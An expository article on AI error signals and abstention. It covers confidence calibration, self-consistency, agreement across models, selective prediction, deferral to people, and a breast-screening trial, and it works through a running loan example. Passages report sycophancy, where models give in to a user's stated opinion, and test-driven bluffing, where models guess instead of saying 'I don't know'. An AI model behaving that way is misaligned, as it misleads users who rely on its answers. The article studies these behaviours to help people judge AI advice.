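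Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that there are infinitely many situations in which the AI is perfectly calibrated but nobody who places more trust in higher confidence can make the best decisions. In these situations, the AI is calibrated overall but not at each level of the person's confidence.

Their remedy is to make the AI's confidence *human-aligned*. If both the AI and the person are at least as confident of an outcome in one case as in another, the outcome should be at least as likely in the first case. A developer can achieve this by calibrating the AI separately at each level of the person's confidence, a form of *multicalibration*. In the example, the officer would first record whether they were confident or doubtful, and the AI would then give the figure in the last column of the table. The officer should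 use that figure without adjusting it, because multiplying it by their own odds would count their doubts twice.

Early evidence for the idea came from existing data on four tasks in which people gave answers before and after seeing an AI's confidence. As the theory assumes, people generally became more confident when the AI was more confident. They did better than the AI alone in only one task, recognising cities in photos, which also had the best alignment. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez advised caution because they had not varied the alignment within any task.

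*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports an experiment with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black. They then saw a calibrated AI's probability and could change their guess. The researchers controlled alignment by choosing which cards to show. In the worst-aligned group, participants tended to see too few red cards when the pile had more red cards than the AI's probability suggested, and too many when it had fewer.

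When participants' first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. Recalibrating the AI to the confidence of people in the worst-aligned group helped much less, raising the share of best final guesses by about two percentage points. The evidence for a gain was weak when the first guess had been poor. The recalibration removed less than half of the largest misalignment, so a more thorough version might do better.

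Alignment may also make an AI easier to learn to use. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that with perfect alignment, the best policy has a single cut-off for the AI's confidence at each level of the person's confidence. If the person has five levels of confidence and the AI has ten, the person has to learn five cut-offs instead of what to do in each of 50 combinations. In simulations with data from two earlier studies, an algorithm that assumed this cut-off structure could learn with fewer serious mistakes than one that didn't, even when the alignment was imperfect.

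## Signals that show where the errors are

In the running example, a person who disagrees with the AI should override it only on evidence with a ratio above 2.67. Having met the loan applicant was evidence of that kind. Other evidence can come from the AI itself, from a second AI or from the type of case. Any observable feature that is more common among an AI's wrong answers than its right ones can help show where the errors are.

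### How to judge a signal

Suppose the AI in the running example marks each answer as "highly confident" or "less confident":

| AI's confidence | Cases | AI wrong | Error rate | Disagreements | Disagreements in which the person is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 14 | 2% | 121 | 5 |
| Lower | 300 | 86 | 28.7% | 99 | 55 |

The *likelihood ratio* of a signal is its rate among wrong answers divided by its rate among right ones. The AI has low confidence in 86 of its 100 wrong answers (86%) and 214 of its 900 right ones (23.8%), so the ratio is 3.6. By Bayes' rule, low confidence multiplies the odds of an error by 3.6, which raises the chance of an error from 10% to 29%.

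To decide whether to override, the person needs to compare how often the AI is less confident in the disagreements the person gets right with how often it is in those the AI gets right. The AI is less confident in 55 of the 60 disagreements in which the person is right (91.7%) and in 44 of the 160 in which the AI is right (27.5%). The ratio of these rates is 3.33, which is above 2.67 (160/60), so the person should override the AI when it is less confident. The gain is small, because overriding corrects 55 errors and introduces 44, which raises the number of right answers from 900 to 911.

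The signal is more useful for deciding what to check. The $20 check is worth its price when the error rate is above 5%, and the highly confident answers are wrong only 2% of the time. Checking just the other 300 costs $6,000 and catches about 69 errors, avoiding $34,400 in losses for a net saving of $28,400. Checking everything saves $20,000, so the signal is worth $8.40 per case, although using it leaves about 11 more errors in the finished work than checking everything would. The person's own opinion no longer affects what to check, because a highly confident AI is wrong only 4.1% of the time even when the person disagrees with it, and a less confident one is wrong 15.4% of the time even when they agree.

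A likelihood ratio describes a single value of a signal, such as "less confident". For a signal with many values, researchers usually measure discrimination by the *area under the ROC curve*, or AUROC. The ROC curve plots, for every possible cut-off, the share of right answers that score above it against the share of wrong answers that do. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half (*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, 2026). A perfect signal has an AUROC of 1 and a useless one has 0.5. In the running example, the right answer has the higher confidence in 65.6% of such pairs and the two tie in 31.1%, so the AUROC is 0.656 + 0.311/2, or about 0.81.

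Measuring an AUROC requires errors, and good AIs may not make enough of them. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports a high AUROC of 0.92 for GPT-5's stated confidence, but the model got fewer than ten questions wrong. GPT-5.5 got none wrong, so its AUROC on that test can't be calculated.

### Calibrated but useless

An AI's confidence can be well calibrated and still not help identify which answers are wrong. An AI that is "90% sure" of all 1,000 answers is perfectly calibrated if 900 of them are correct, but its confidence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and an AUROC of 0.5. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this as a reason to report AUROC alongside *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

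Real models can come close to this extreme. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared several signals in small, older Qwen models. After rescaling, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was only 3 percentage points for the models' stated confidence, against 7 for the agreement between repeated answers. But stated confidence stayed close to the models' overall accuracy of 28%, much like a weather forecaster who gives the historical average every day. Agreement between repeated answers was about twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones.

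An advisor's confidence can also be far too high and still help separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), Microsoft-Decision-1 was badly overconfident, with an average gap of 33 points, but its AUROC was 0.81. Someone with a record of its past answers could correct for the overconfidence by looking up how often it was right at each confidence level. Such a correction can't fix a signal that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 was 97% confident on average in a task where it was right 53% of the time. Rescaling removed almost all of the overconfidence but left the AUROC at about 0.62.

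### Stated confidence

The easiest signal to get is the AI's own statement of how sure it is, usually a number from 0 to 100 that the person requests along with the answer. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested this on questions about changes in land that AI agents investigated with satellite images:

| Model | AUROC | Answers with stated confidence of at least 90% | Share of those that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
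| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.84 | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.79 | 1.9% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 45.4% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.76 | 41.3% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 89.1% | 84.9% |

All five models were more confident on average when they were right, so their confidence gave some indication of which answers to trust. But an answer given with 90% confidence was much less likely to be right if it came from Gemini 3 Flash than from GPT-6 Astra. A person therefore needs a separate confidence cut-off for each AI, and following the more confident of two AIs is not a reliable way to settle a disagreement between them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied trivia tournaments in which human teams worked with AI systems that different people had built. Teams rarely relied on the systems' confidence scores, and when they did, they chose correctly only 52.3%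 of the time.

Many models are confident even when they are wrong. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of models from six companies, 72% of the wrong answers came with a stated confidence of about 80 or more. Confidence could still help identify errors if right answers came with even higher confidence, but it is less useful when a model hardly varies it. GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence between 90 and 100 for almost all of its answers, averaging about 98, and was right about 82% of the time.

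Models also tend to reuse the same few confidence values. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found that 92% of stated confidences fell on five values, which leaves many answers with the same confidence.

An AI's expressed confidence can also depend on how a person asks for it. Ghosh and colleagues had models express confidence as a number, as a label such as "fairly confident", and by choosing whether to answer or pass. The three measures barely correlated. In the third version, a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, so a model should answer whenever its confidence is above 67%. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had reported at least 90% confidence. Larger models may be more consistent, but it is safer to use the same wording every time, including when auditing the AI.

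### Token probabilities

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter it chooses can serve as a measure of confidence. For other questions, *The First Token Knows* (2026) takes the first meaningful token of the answer and measures how concentrated the probabilities are:

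confidence = 1 − H / log K, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The pᵢ are the probabilities of the K = 100 most likely tokens, rescaled to add up to 1. The confidence is 1 if a single token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely.

*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested six models that give a probability for the option they select. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.78 to 0.90. Among answers given a probability of at least 90%, the error rate was 1.7% for Jev 1.13, 2.7% for GPT-6 Luna Decisions and 10.8% for Solar Decide. With the $20 check, a person could leave these answers unchecked if they came from Jev 1.13 or GPT-6 Luna Decisions, but not if they came from Solar Decide.

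This signal works less well for models that reason before they answer. For these models, the probability of the first token doesn't measure confidence in the final answer, as *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) points out. Measuring token probability at the final answer may not help much either, because by then the reasoning has usually settled what the model will write. Many commercial chatbots also don't show users token probabilities.

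### Agreement across repeated samples

Language models usually have some randomness in their output, so a person can ask the same question several times and measure *self-consistency*, the share of answers that match the most common one.

Simple matching fails when answers use different words for the same thing. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues published a solution called *semantic entropy*, which groups the answers by meaning and applies the formula for H above to the groups' shares. Suppose someone asks ten times when Bob Marley's home became a museum. Six answers give 1986, in various wordings, and four give 1987. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or 0.67. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.3 if all ten differed.

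A model can also repeat the same mistake every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 answers per question in each run. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of runs, and its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those runs. It was more consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate. A small follow-up with three Claude models found the same pattern. Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, but 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% for the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6.

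Some of this consistency came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer on only 56% of 48 questions. A person who repeats a question should therefore reword it or reorder the options, since an answer that stays the same is less likely to have come from the wording or order.

Repetition works better in combination with stated confidence. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested both signals on three mid-sized open models:

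| Signal | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one answer | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Self-consistency, eight answers | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Average of both signals, two answers | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Asking twice and averaging the two signals gave a higher AUROC than asking eight times and counting matches, at a quarter of the cost.

### Agreement among different models

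A person can also ask several AIs the same question. The classic argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If every advisor is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of advisors grows. If three independent advisors are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, extended the theorem to what the person sees. They count a panel as split if at least two advisors are on each side of a yes-or-no question. For K independent advisors who are each right with probability p and wrong with probability q, the chance of a split is

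1 − q^(K−1) × (Kp + q) − p^(K−1) × (Kq + p)

With 20 advisors who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the person sees a split 61% of the time. If each advisor is right less than 80% of the time, a split becomes more likely than a correct majority once there are enough advisors. At 70%, this happens with 14 advisors. Even an ideal panel can therefore look divided, and a person who distrusts every split would reject good advice.

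The margin of a vote shows how much to trust the majority. If both answers were equally likely at the start, each vote for an answer multiplies its odds by p/q, and each vote against divides them by p/q. An 8–6 vote among advisors who are right 70% of the time gives odds of (0.7/0.3)², or 5.4 to 1, so the majority is right 84.5% of the time, the same as when two such advisors agree and no others vote.

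All of this depends on independence. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two AIs are wrong together. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both are wrong in this share of cases:

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

Suppose a second AI, also with an error rate of 10%, judges the 1,000 cases in the running example:

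| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | They agree | Error rate when they agree | Agreement multiplies the odds that they are right by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 820 | 1.2% | 9 |
| 0.4 | 46 | 892 | 5.2% | 2 |

If the errors were independent, the person could skip the $20 check whenever the AIs agreed. With a correlation of 0.4, nearly half of the first AI's errors go unnoticed because the AIs agree. The error rate among the agreed answers is then just above 5%, the point at which the check becomes worth its cost, so checking them is still worthwhile.

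A correlation of about 0.4 is realistic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average of 0.39 among nine models from seven companies that judged how pairs of sentences relate. Kohli estimates that n models with correlation ρ are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. The nine models were worth 2.2 votes, and at that correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if they were independent. Unanimity was still a useful signal, because the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when the models didn't all agree. Unanimity was about four times as common when the majority was right as when it was wrong.

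Disagreement among AIs shows that at least one of them is wrong, but even on questions with more than two options, AIs that are wrong often choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, wrong answers from 349 models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right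 on 90.5%.

Getting a second opinion from a different company's AI doesn't help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested open models by reading their judgements from their internal activity. With one of their two methods, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, that share rose slightly. They found that a model's error rate matters at least as much as how different it is from its partner.

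No method of choosing among models' answers can find the right one when every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems (5.2%), more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. Newer models would probably solve some of these problems.

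### Agreement from an advisor that knows the person's view

An AI's agreement is least informative when the conversation has revealed the user's opinion, because language models tend to agree with their users, a tendency called *sycophancy*. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* warns that users may take sycophantic answers as definitive, particularly when the answers match what they already believe.

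The running example shows how much information is lost. The AI answers without seeing the person's answer. It agrees with the person in 740 of the 800 cases where they are right (92.5%) and in 40 of the 200 where they are wrong (20%). The AI is about 4.6 times as likely to agree when the person is right, so its agreement raises the odds that they are right from 4:1 to 18.5:1.

Now suppose the person states their view first, and the AI gives in on a random half of the 220 disagreements. It then agrees in 770 of the cases where the person is right (96%) and 120 of the cases where they are wrong (60%). The ratio of these two rates falls to 1.6, and the odds that the person is right after the AI agrees fall to 6.4 to 1. An AI that always gave in would leave the odds at 4 to 1, where they were before the person asked.

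This AI also gets only 850 cases right instead of 900, so an audit that used neutral questions would underestimate its error rate. Asking more AIs doesn't solve the problem if all of them have seen the same opinion. But their disagreement with that opinion is still informative. If an AI gives in mainly when it is unsure, its objections are more likely than usual to be right.

The simplest remedy is to ask for the AI's answer before revealing one's own, in a question that doesn't hint at it. Someone who has already given their view can start a new conversation. But agreement can mislead even when nobody has influenced the AI. In the trivia tournaments, when one AI gave the same wrong answer as the human team, teams failed to adopt an available correct answer 64.5% of the time.

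### Sources, difficulty and subject

If an AI links to its sources, the person can check whether they support the answer. Clear support from a reliable page is strong evidence that the answer is right, but a lack of full support can be weak evidence that it's wrong. In Oumi's test of Google's AI Overviews, 56% of the correct answers linked to pages that didn't fully support them. Even if every wrong answer had this problem, it would be only 1.8 times (1 / 0.56) as common among wrong answers as among correct ones. Finding it would therefore raise the chance of an error from 9% to at most 15%.

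The mere appearance of evidence is a poorer guide to whether an answer is right. Gor and colleagues analysed which features of the AIs' explanations were associated with right answers and which with the answers that teams chose. Teams tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or repeated the question's wording. Right answers were more strongly associated with explanations that showed an understanding of the question and reasoned coherently. Explanations that drew on specific clues in the question were associated with both right answers and teams' choices.

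The type of case is often the easiest signal to get, because the person knows it before the AI answers. In the earlier example of routine and unusual cases, the AI made 68 of its 100 errors in the 200 unusual ones. Unusual cases are 4.6 times as common among wrong answers as among right ones, and the type of case has an AUROC of 0.77, a little below the 0.81 for the AI's confidence. The words of a question can also indicate its difficulty. Ghosh and colleagues found that on most sets of factual questions, a simple program that used only the question's words could predict whether a model would give inconsistent answers about as well as a program that used the model's internal state.

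The subject also affects how well other signals work. For the models Del and colleagues tested, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.79 in engineering but only 0.57 in law, little better than chance.

An AI's stated confidence may also barely drop on a type of question that is hard for it. In *EarthRecord*, Gemini 3 Flash was right on 92% of questions that it could answer by calculation but only 66% of those that needed a map, while its average stated confidence fell from 94% to 91%. A user who relied on confidence alone would miss most of this difference. Keeping separate accuracy records for the two kinds of question would show the user that the answers that needed a map should be checked.

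## Letting the advisor abstain

In the running example, the AI's confidence shows which 300 answers are most worth checking. Confidence can also be used for *selective prediction*, in which a system answers only when it is confident enough and otherwise abstains. If the AI answers only when its confidence is high, it gives 700 answers, and 14 of them are wrong.

### When abstaining is worth its cost

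C. K. Chow published the rule for when to abstain in 1970. Let e be the chance that the answer would be wrong, L the loss from a wrong answer, and a the cost of abstaining, such as the fee of a specialist who then takes the case. Answering costs e × L on average, and abstaining always costs a. The system should therefore answer if

e < a / L

This is the checking rule again, for a check that costs a and catches every error.

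Suppose a wrong answer costs $500 and abstaining costs $50. The AI should then answer when its chance of error is below 10%. Its highly confident answers are wrong 2% of the time and the others 28.7% of the time, so it should answer the 700 questions on which it is highly confident and abstain on the other 300. This costs 14 × $500 + 300 × $50 = $22,000. Answering everything and answering nothing would each cost $50,000, so someone who knew only the overall error rate of 10% would see no reason to prefer one to the other.

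The costs don't have to be exact, because abstaining on the 300 uncertain cases is the best policy whenever each abstention costs between $10 and $143. Below $10 the AI should never answer, and above $143 it should always answer.

### Fewer errors, fewer answers

The *answer rate* is the share of cases a selective system answers. Raising the confidence threshold lowers the answer rate and, if the confidence is any good, the error rate among the answers:

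| What the AI answers | Answer rate | Right answers | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| The 700 confident cases and a random half of the others | 85% | 793 | 57 | 6.7% |
| The 700 confident cases | 70% | 686 | 14 | 2% |
| A random 700 cases | 70% | 630 | 70 | 10% |

The last row shows that abstaining doesn't reduce the error rate by itself. The signal must also distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so abstaining doesn't help an AI that is "90% sure" of every answer.

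Even with a good signal, the AI withholds 214 right answers to avoid 86 wrong ones when it abstains on 300 cases. Almost any system can reach a 2% error rate by answering only the easiest questions, so advertising such a rate means little without the answer rate.

### Choosing the threshold

Chow's rule requires someone to specify how bad an error is relative to an abstention. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that this is often hard, for example when a self-driving car hands control back to its driver. Their method instead has the user set the highest acceptable error rate, and an algorithm searches for the confidence threshold that stays within that limit and allows as many answers as possible. The confidence scores only have to rank the cases, so they don't need to be calibrated.

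An error rate measured on test cases may be low by luck, especially if someone tries many thresholds and keeps the one that looks best. The method allows for this:

1. Choose the highest acceptable error rate, r, and a small probability, δ, that the guarantee fails.
2. Collect m graded cases that nobody used to train the system, and sort them by confidence.
3. Set the threshold at the middle case. Count the n cases at or above it and the k errors among them.
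4. Calculate an upper bound, b, on the true error rate at this threshold (see below).
5. If b is below r, lower the threshold so that the system answers more. Otherwise raise it. Each move halves the range that is left, so the search takes about log₂ m steps.

The bound in the fourth step is the value of b that solves

Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / s, summed from j = 0 to k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n, and s is the number of steps in the search. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true error rate were b. Dividing δ by s makes up for trying several thresholds.

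Suppose the 1,000 cases in the running example are the graded ones and δ is 5%. The search takes ten steps, so the right side is 0.5%. For 14 errors in 700 answers, b is 3.8%, so the person can be 95% confident that the true error rate is no higher than that, nearly twice the 2% they observed. If they had fixed the threshold in advance, the bound would be 3.1%. Small audits support only loose guarantees. With one error in 70 answers, the bound is 6.6% even if the threshold is fixed in advance.

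Geifman and El-Yaniv tried the method on a network that sorted small photos into ten categories and got about 6.5% of them wrong when it answered every time. They used about 5,000 photos to set the threshold and another 5,000 to test it, with δ at 0.1%:

| Highest acceptable error rate | Answer rate in the test | Error rate in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
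| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |

The choice of confidence signal mattered more on ImageNet, a harder set of photos. When the network answered 60% of cases, its error rate was 10% with one signal and over 20% with another.

The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the graded ones. It also applies to the answered cases as a whole, so the error rate for one kind of case, such as unusual loan applications, may be well above the limit.

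### Why language models guess

A language model can abstain by answering "I don't know", but most tests give that answer zero points, the same as a wrong answer. A right answer earns one point, so even a wild guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that nine of ten popular tests gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that training models to do well on such tests teaches them to bluff. They asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

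They propose that tests state a *confidence target*, t, in the instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right can then expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than t, so guessing below the target loses points on average. With a target of 75%, for instance, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model that is 60% sure can expect to lose 0.6 points by answering. (The paper gives the penalty for 75% as two points, but its own formula gives three.) The scheme is Chow's rule in the form of a test score.

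The AI in the running example would get these scores:

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score if it answers everything | Score if it abstains on the 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 900 | 686 |
| 50% | 1 | 800 | 672 |
| 75% | 3 | 600 | 644 |
| 90% | 9 | 0 | 560 |

The AI is right in 71.3% of the uncertain cases, so it should answer them when the target is below 71.3% and abstain when the target is higher. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the target because some users are better served by a model that answers more often and others by one that abstains more often. A single model could serve both groups if it adjusted to the target it was given.

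Users can also put a target in their own questions, but the model may not apply it accurately. The models that Ghosh and colleagues tested often passed on questions even though they reported high confidence and the scoring favoured answering. Kalai and colleagues suggest checking whether a model adjusts as it should by comparing its accuracy and errors at several targets.

Without a stated target, a model uses whatever threshold it picked up in training. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates this threshold for Gemma 27B, one of Google's open models. The model tended to abstain only when its confidence was below about 39%, which would be the right policy if a wrong answer lost 0.63 points. A user who would lose more than that from a wrong answer would want it to abstain more often.

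### How often current models abstain

The best models now answer most hard factual questions correctly, but differ greatly in what they do with the rest. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and has no penalty for declining, which is equivalent to a confidence target of 50%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67 out of 100. It gets 79% of the questions right, which implies that it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. About 13% of its full answers are therefore wrong. In November 2025, when the test still included easier questions, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored slightly above zero.

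The same test reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right. This works out to about 57% for Fable 5.2. It is 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, so when they don't give the right answer, they nearly always decline or give a partial one. The next lowest rate, 8%, is for LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model. A low hallucination rate therefore doesn't prove that a model knows much, since a model could reach zero by never answering.

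Which model is best depends on how bad a wrong answer is. With a confidence target of 90%, Fable 5.2's answers would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, which is worse than declining every question, though the model might decline more often if it were told about the penalty. *SAGE-QA* (2026) found a similar trade-off on about 10,000 questions about short passages, some of them unanswerable from the passage. A Gemini model matched the reference answer on 283 more of the answerable questions than a Claude model did, but it also answered 138 more of the unanswerable ones. Claude does better if answering an unanswerable question is more than about twice as bad as missing a match, and Gemini does better otherwise.

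Leading models answered 8.5% to 11.3% of the unanswerable questions in that study, and open models without extra training answered 29% to 51%. Models do worse when a question looks answerable. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed the right answer from multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of eleven models, chose a wrong answer 17% to 54% of the time, depending on the subject, and the Qwen models did so at least 90% of the time.

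A model's abstention rate may reflect a general tendency to abstain more than uncertainty about particular questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight leading models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the right answer was among the options, abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63%, with OpenAI models at both extremes. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one should have made abstaining far more common, but it raised the rates by only five percentage points on average. A user of the model that abstained most would have missed most of the right answers and had little warning about the questions that had none.

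Training can make models abstain more selectively. After *SAGE-QA* fine-tuned three open models on this kind of question, the models answered fewer unanswerable questions and wrongly declined fewer answerable ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how the developers of a family of open models prepare such training. They generate factual questions and mark "I don't know" as the right response wherever the answer depends on an unstated source or date. They then have a model attempt each question four times and discard attempts that are wrong or only partly right. This should teach a model to decline ambiguous questions, but it may do less for clear questions that the model gets wrong.

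### Who takes the abstained cases

Chow's rule assumes we know how bad it is to abstain, but that depends on what happens to the case next. If a person takes it, they may get it wrong too. Researchers who study *learning to defer* train a system to decide whether the AI or a person should answer each case. If all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to defer when the person is more likely to be right than the AI. The AI should therefore keep a hard case if the person is even more likely to get it wrong.

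In the running example, the person gets 225 of the 300 uncertain cases right (75%) and the AI gets 214 right (71.3%). Deferring all 300 to the person raises the total from 900 right answers to 911 (90.0% to 91.1%). Overriding the AI whenever it is less confident gives the same total, but deferral is less work because the person judges 300 cases instead of 1,000.

The gain in accuracy is small because the cases that are hard for the AI are also hard for the person. The person gets 75% of the deferred cases right, compared with 82% of the 700 the AI keeps. Someone who applied the person's overall accuracy of 80% to the deferred cases would expect 926 right answers instead of 911. The person makes 75 of the 89 remaining errors, so the AI's 2% error rate on the cases it keeps is a poor guide to how well the whole arrangement works.

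Deferral would do harm if the person were right in fewer than 71.3% of the uncertain cases. At 65%, for example, the total would fall to 881. A specialist who got 95% of these cases right would raise it to 971, so finding a better person for the hard cases may be more useful than improving the AI's threshold.

### What the deferring system has to know

To apply the deferral rule, a system has to estimate the person's chance of being right in each case accurately enough to tell whether it is above or below the AI's. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a system with calibrated estimates makes the best possible choices if and only if it groups cases finely enough to separate those in which the person is better from those in which the AI is better. They also recommend giving the system the AI's confidence directly. Most earlier designs estimated the person's accuracy from the details of the case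 alone, so they would also have to infer the AI's confidence from those details.

This becomes harder as the person's expertise becomes more specific. A system that could follow every distinction an expert makes would have learned much of what the expert knows, and might work without the expert.

Worse, the person's advantage often comes from information the system cannot see. Suppose that the 56 disagreements in which the person has met the loan applicant are all among the 300 uncertain cases, which divide like this:

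| Uncertain cases | Cases | Person right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person has met the applicant | 120 | 100 | 76 |
| Person has not met the applicant | 180 | 125 | 138 |
| Total | 300 | 225 | 214 |

The best policy is to defer only the 120 cases in the first row, which gives 686 + 100 + 138 = 924 right answers. But if the system has no record of who has met whom, it cannot tell the 300 cases apart. It can only compare the person's 225 right answers with its own 214, so it defers all 300 cases and the total is 911. If the person had got only 110 of the other 180 cases right, their total would have been 210, and the system would have deferred nothing, although deferring the 120 would still have given 924.

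Better training on the same records can't fix this. Nalisnick and colleagues show that a system without the person's information can at best use the person's accuracy averaged over everything the system can't see. This does no harm only if the hidden information never changes whether the person or the system is more likely to be right. Their proof doesn't show how large the loss is in practice, but the problem matters for deferral because private information is one of the main reasons to involve a person.

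One remedy is to let the person make the final choice. If the AI passes on all 300 cases with its own answers, the person can accept those answers except when they have met the applicant, which gives 924 right answers. An AI that only responds "I don't know" withholds answers that are right 71.3% of the time, and the person may need them. The bank could also record which applicants its staff have met so that the system can use this information.

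### Dividing real cases

Online platforms already divide work between AI and people. In content moderation, Nalisnick and colleagues note, a model usually detects obviously prohibited posts and people decide the ambiguous ones. The best evidence on dividing cases comes from breast cancer screening. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although very few show cancer.

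In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a system called Transpara rated the risk of each mammogram. Low- and intermediate-risk mammograms went to one radiologist and high-risk ones went to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. About 90% of the examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The AI also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. It determined how much human attention each case received, but never cleared a woman on its own.

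*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the main result, which concerns *interval cancers*. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one.

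| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support reduced the radiologists' reading by 44% and found 29% more cancers without a significant increase in false alarms. The trial mainly tested whether AI support would lead to more interval cancers, and it ruled out an increase of 20% or more. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers.

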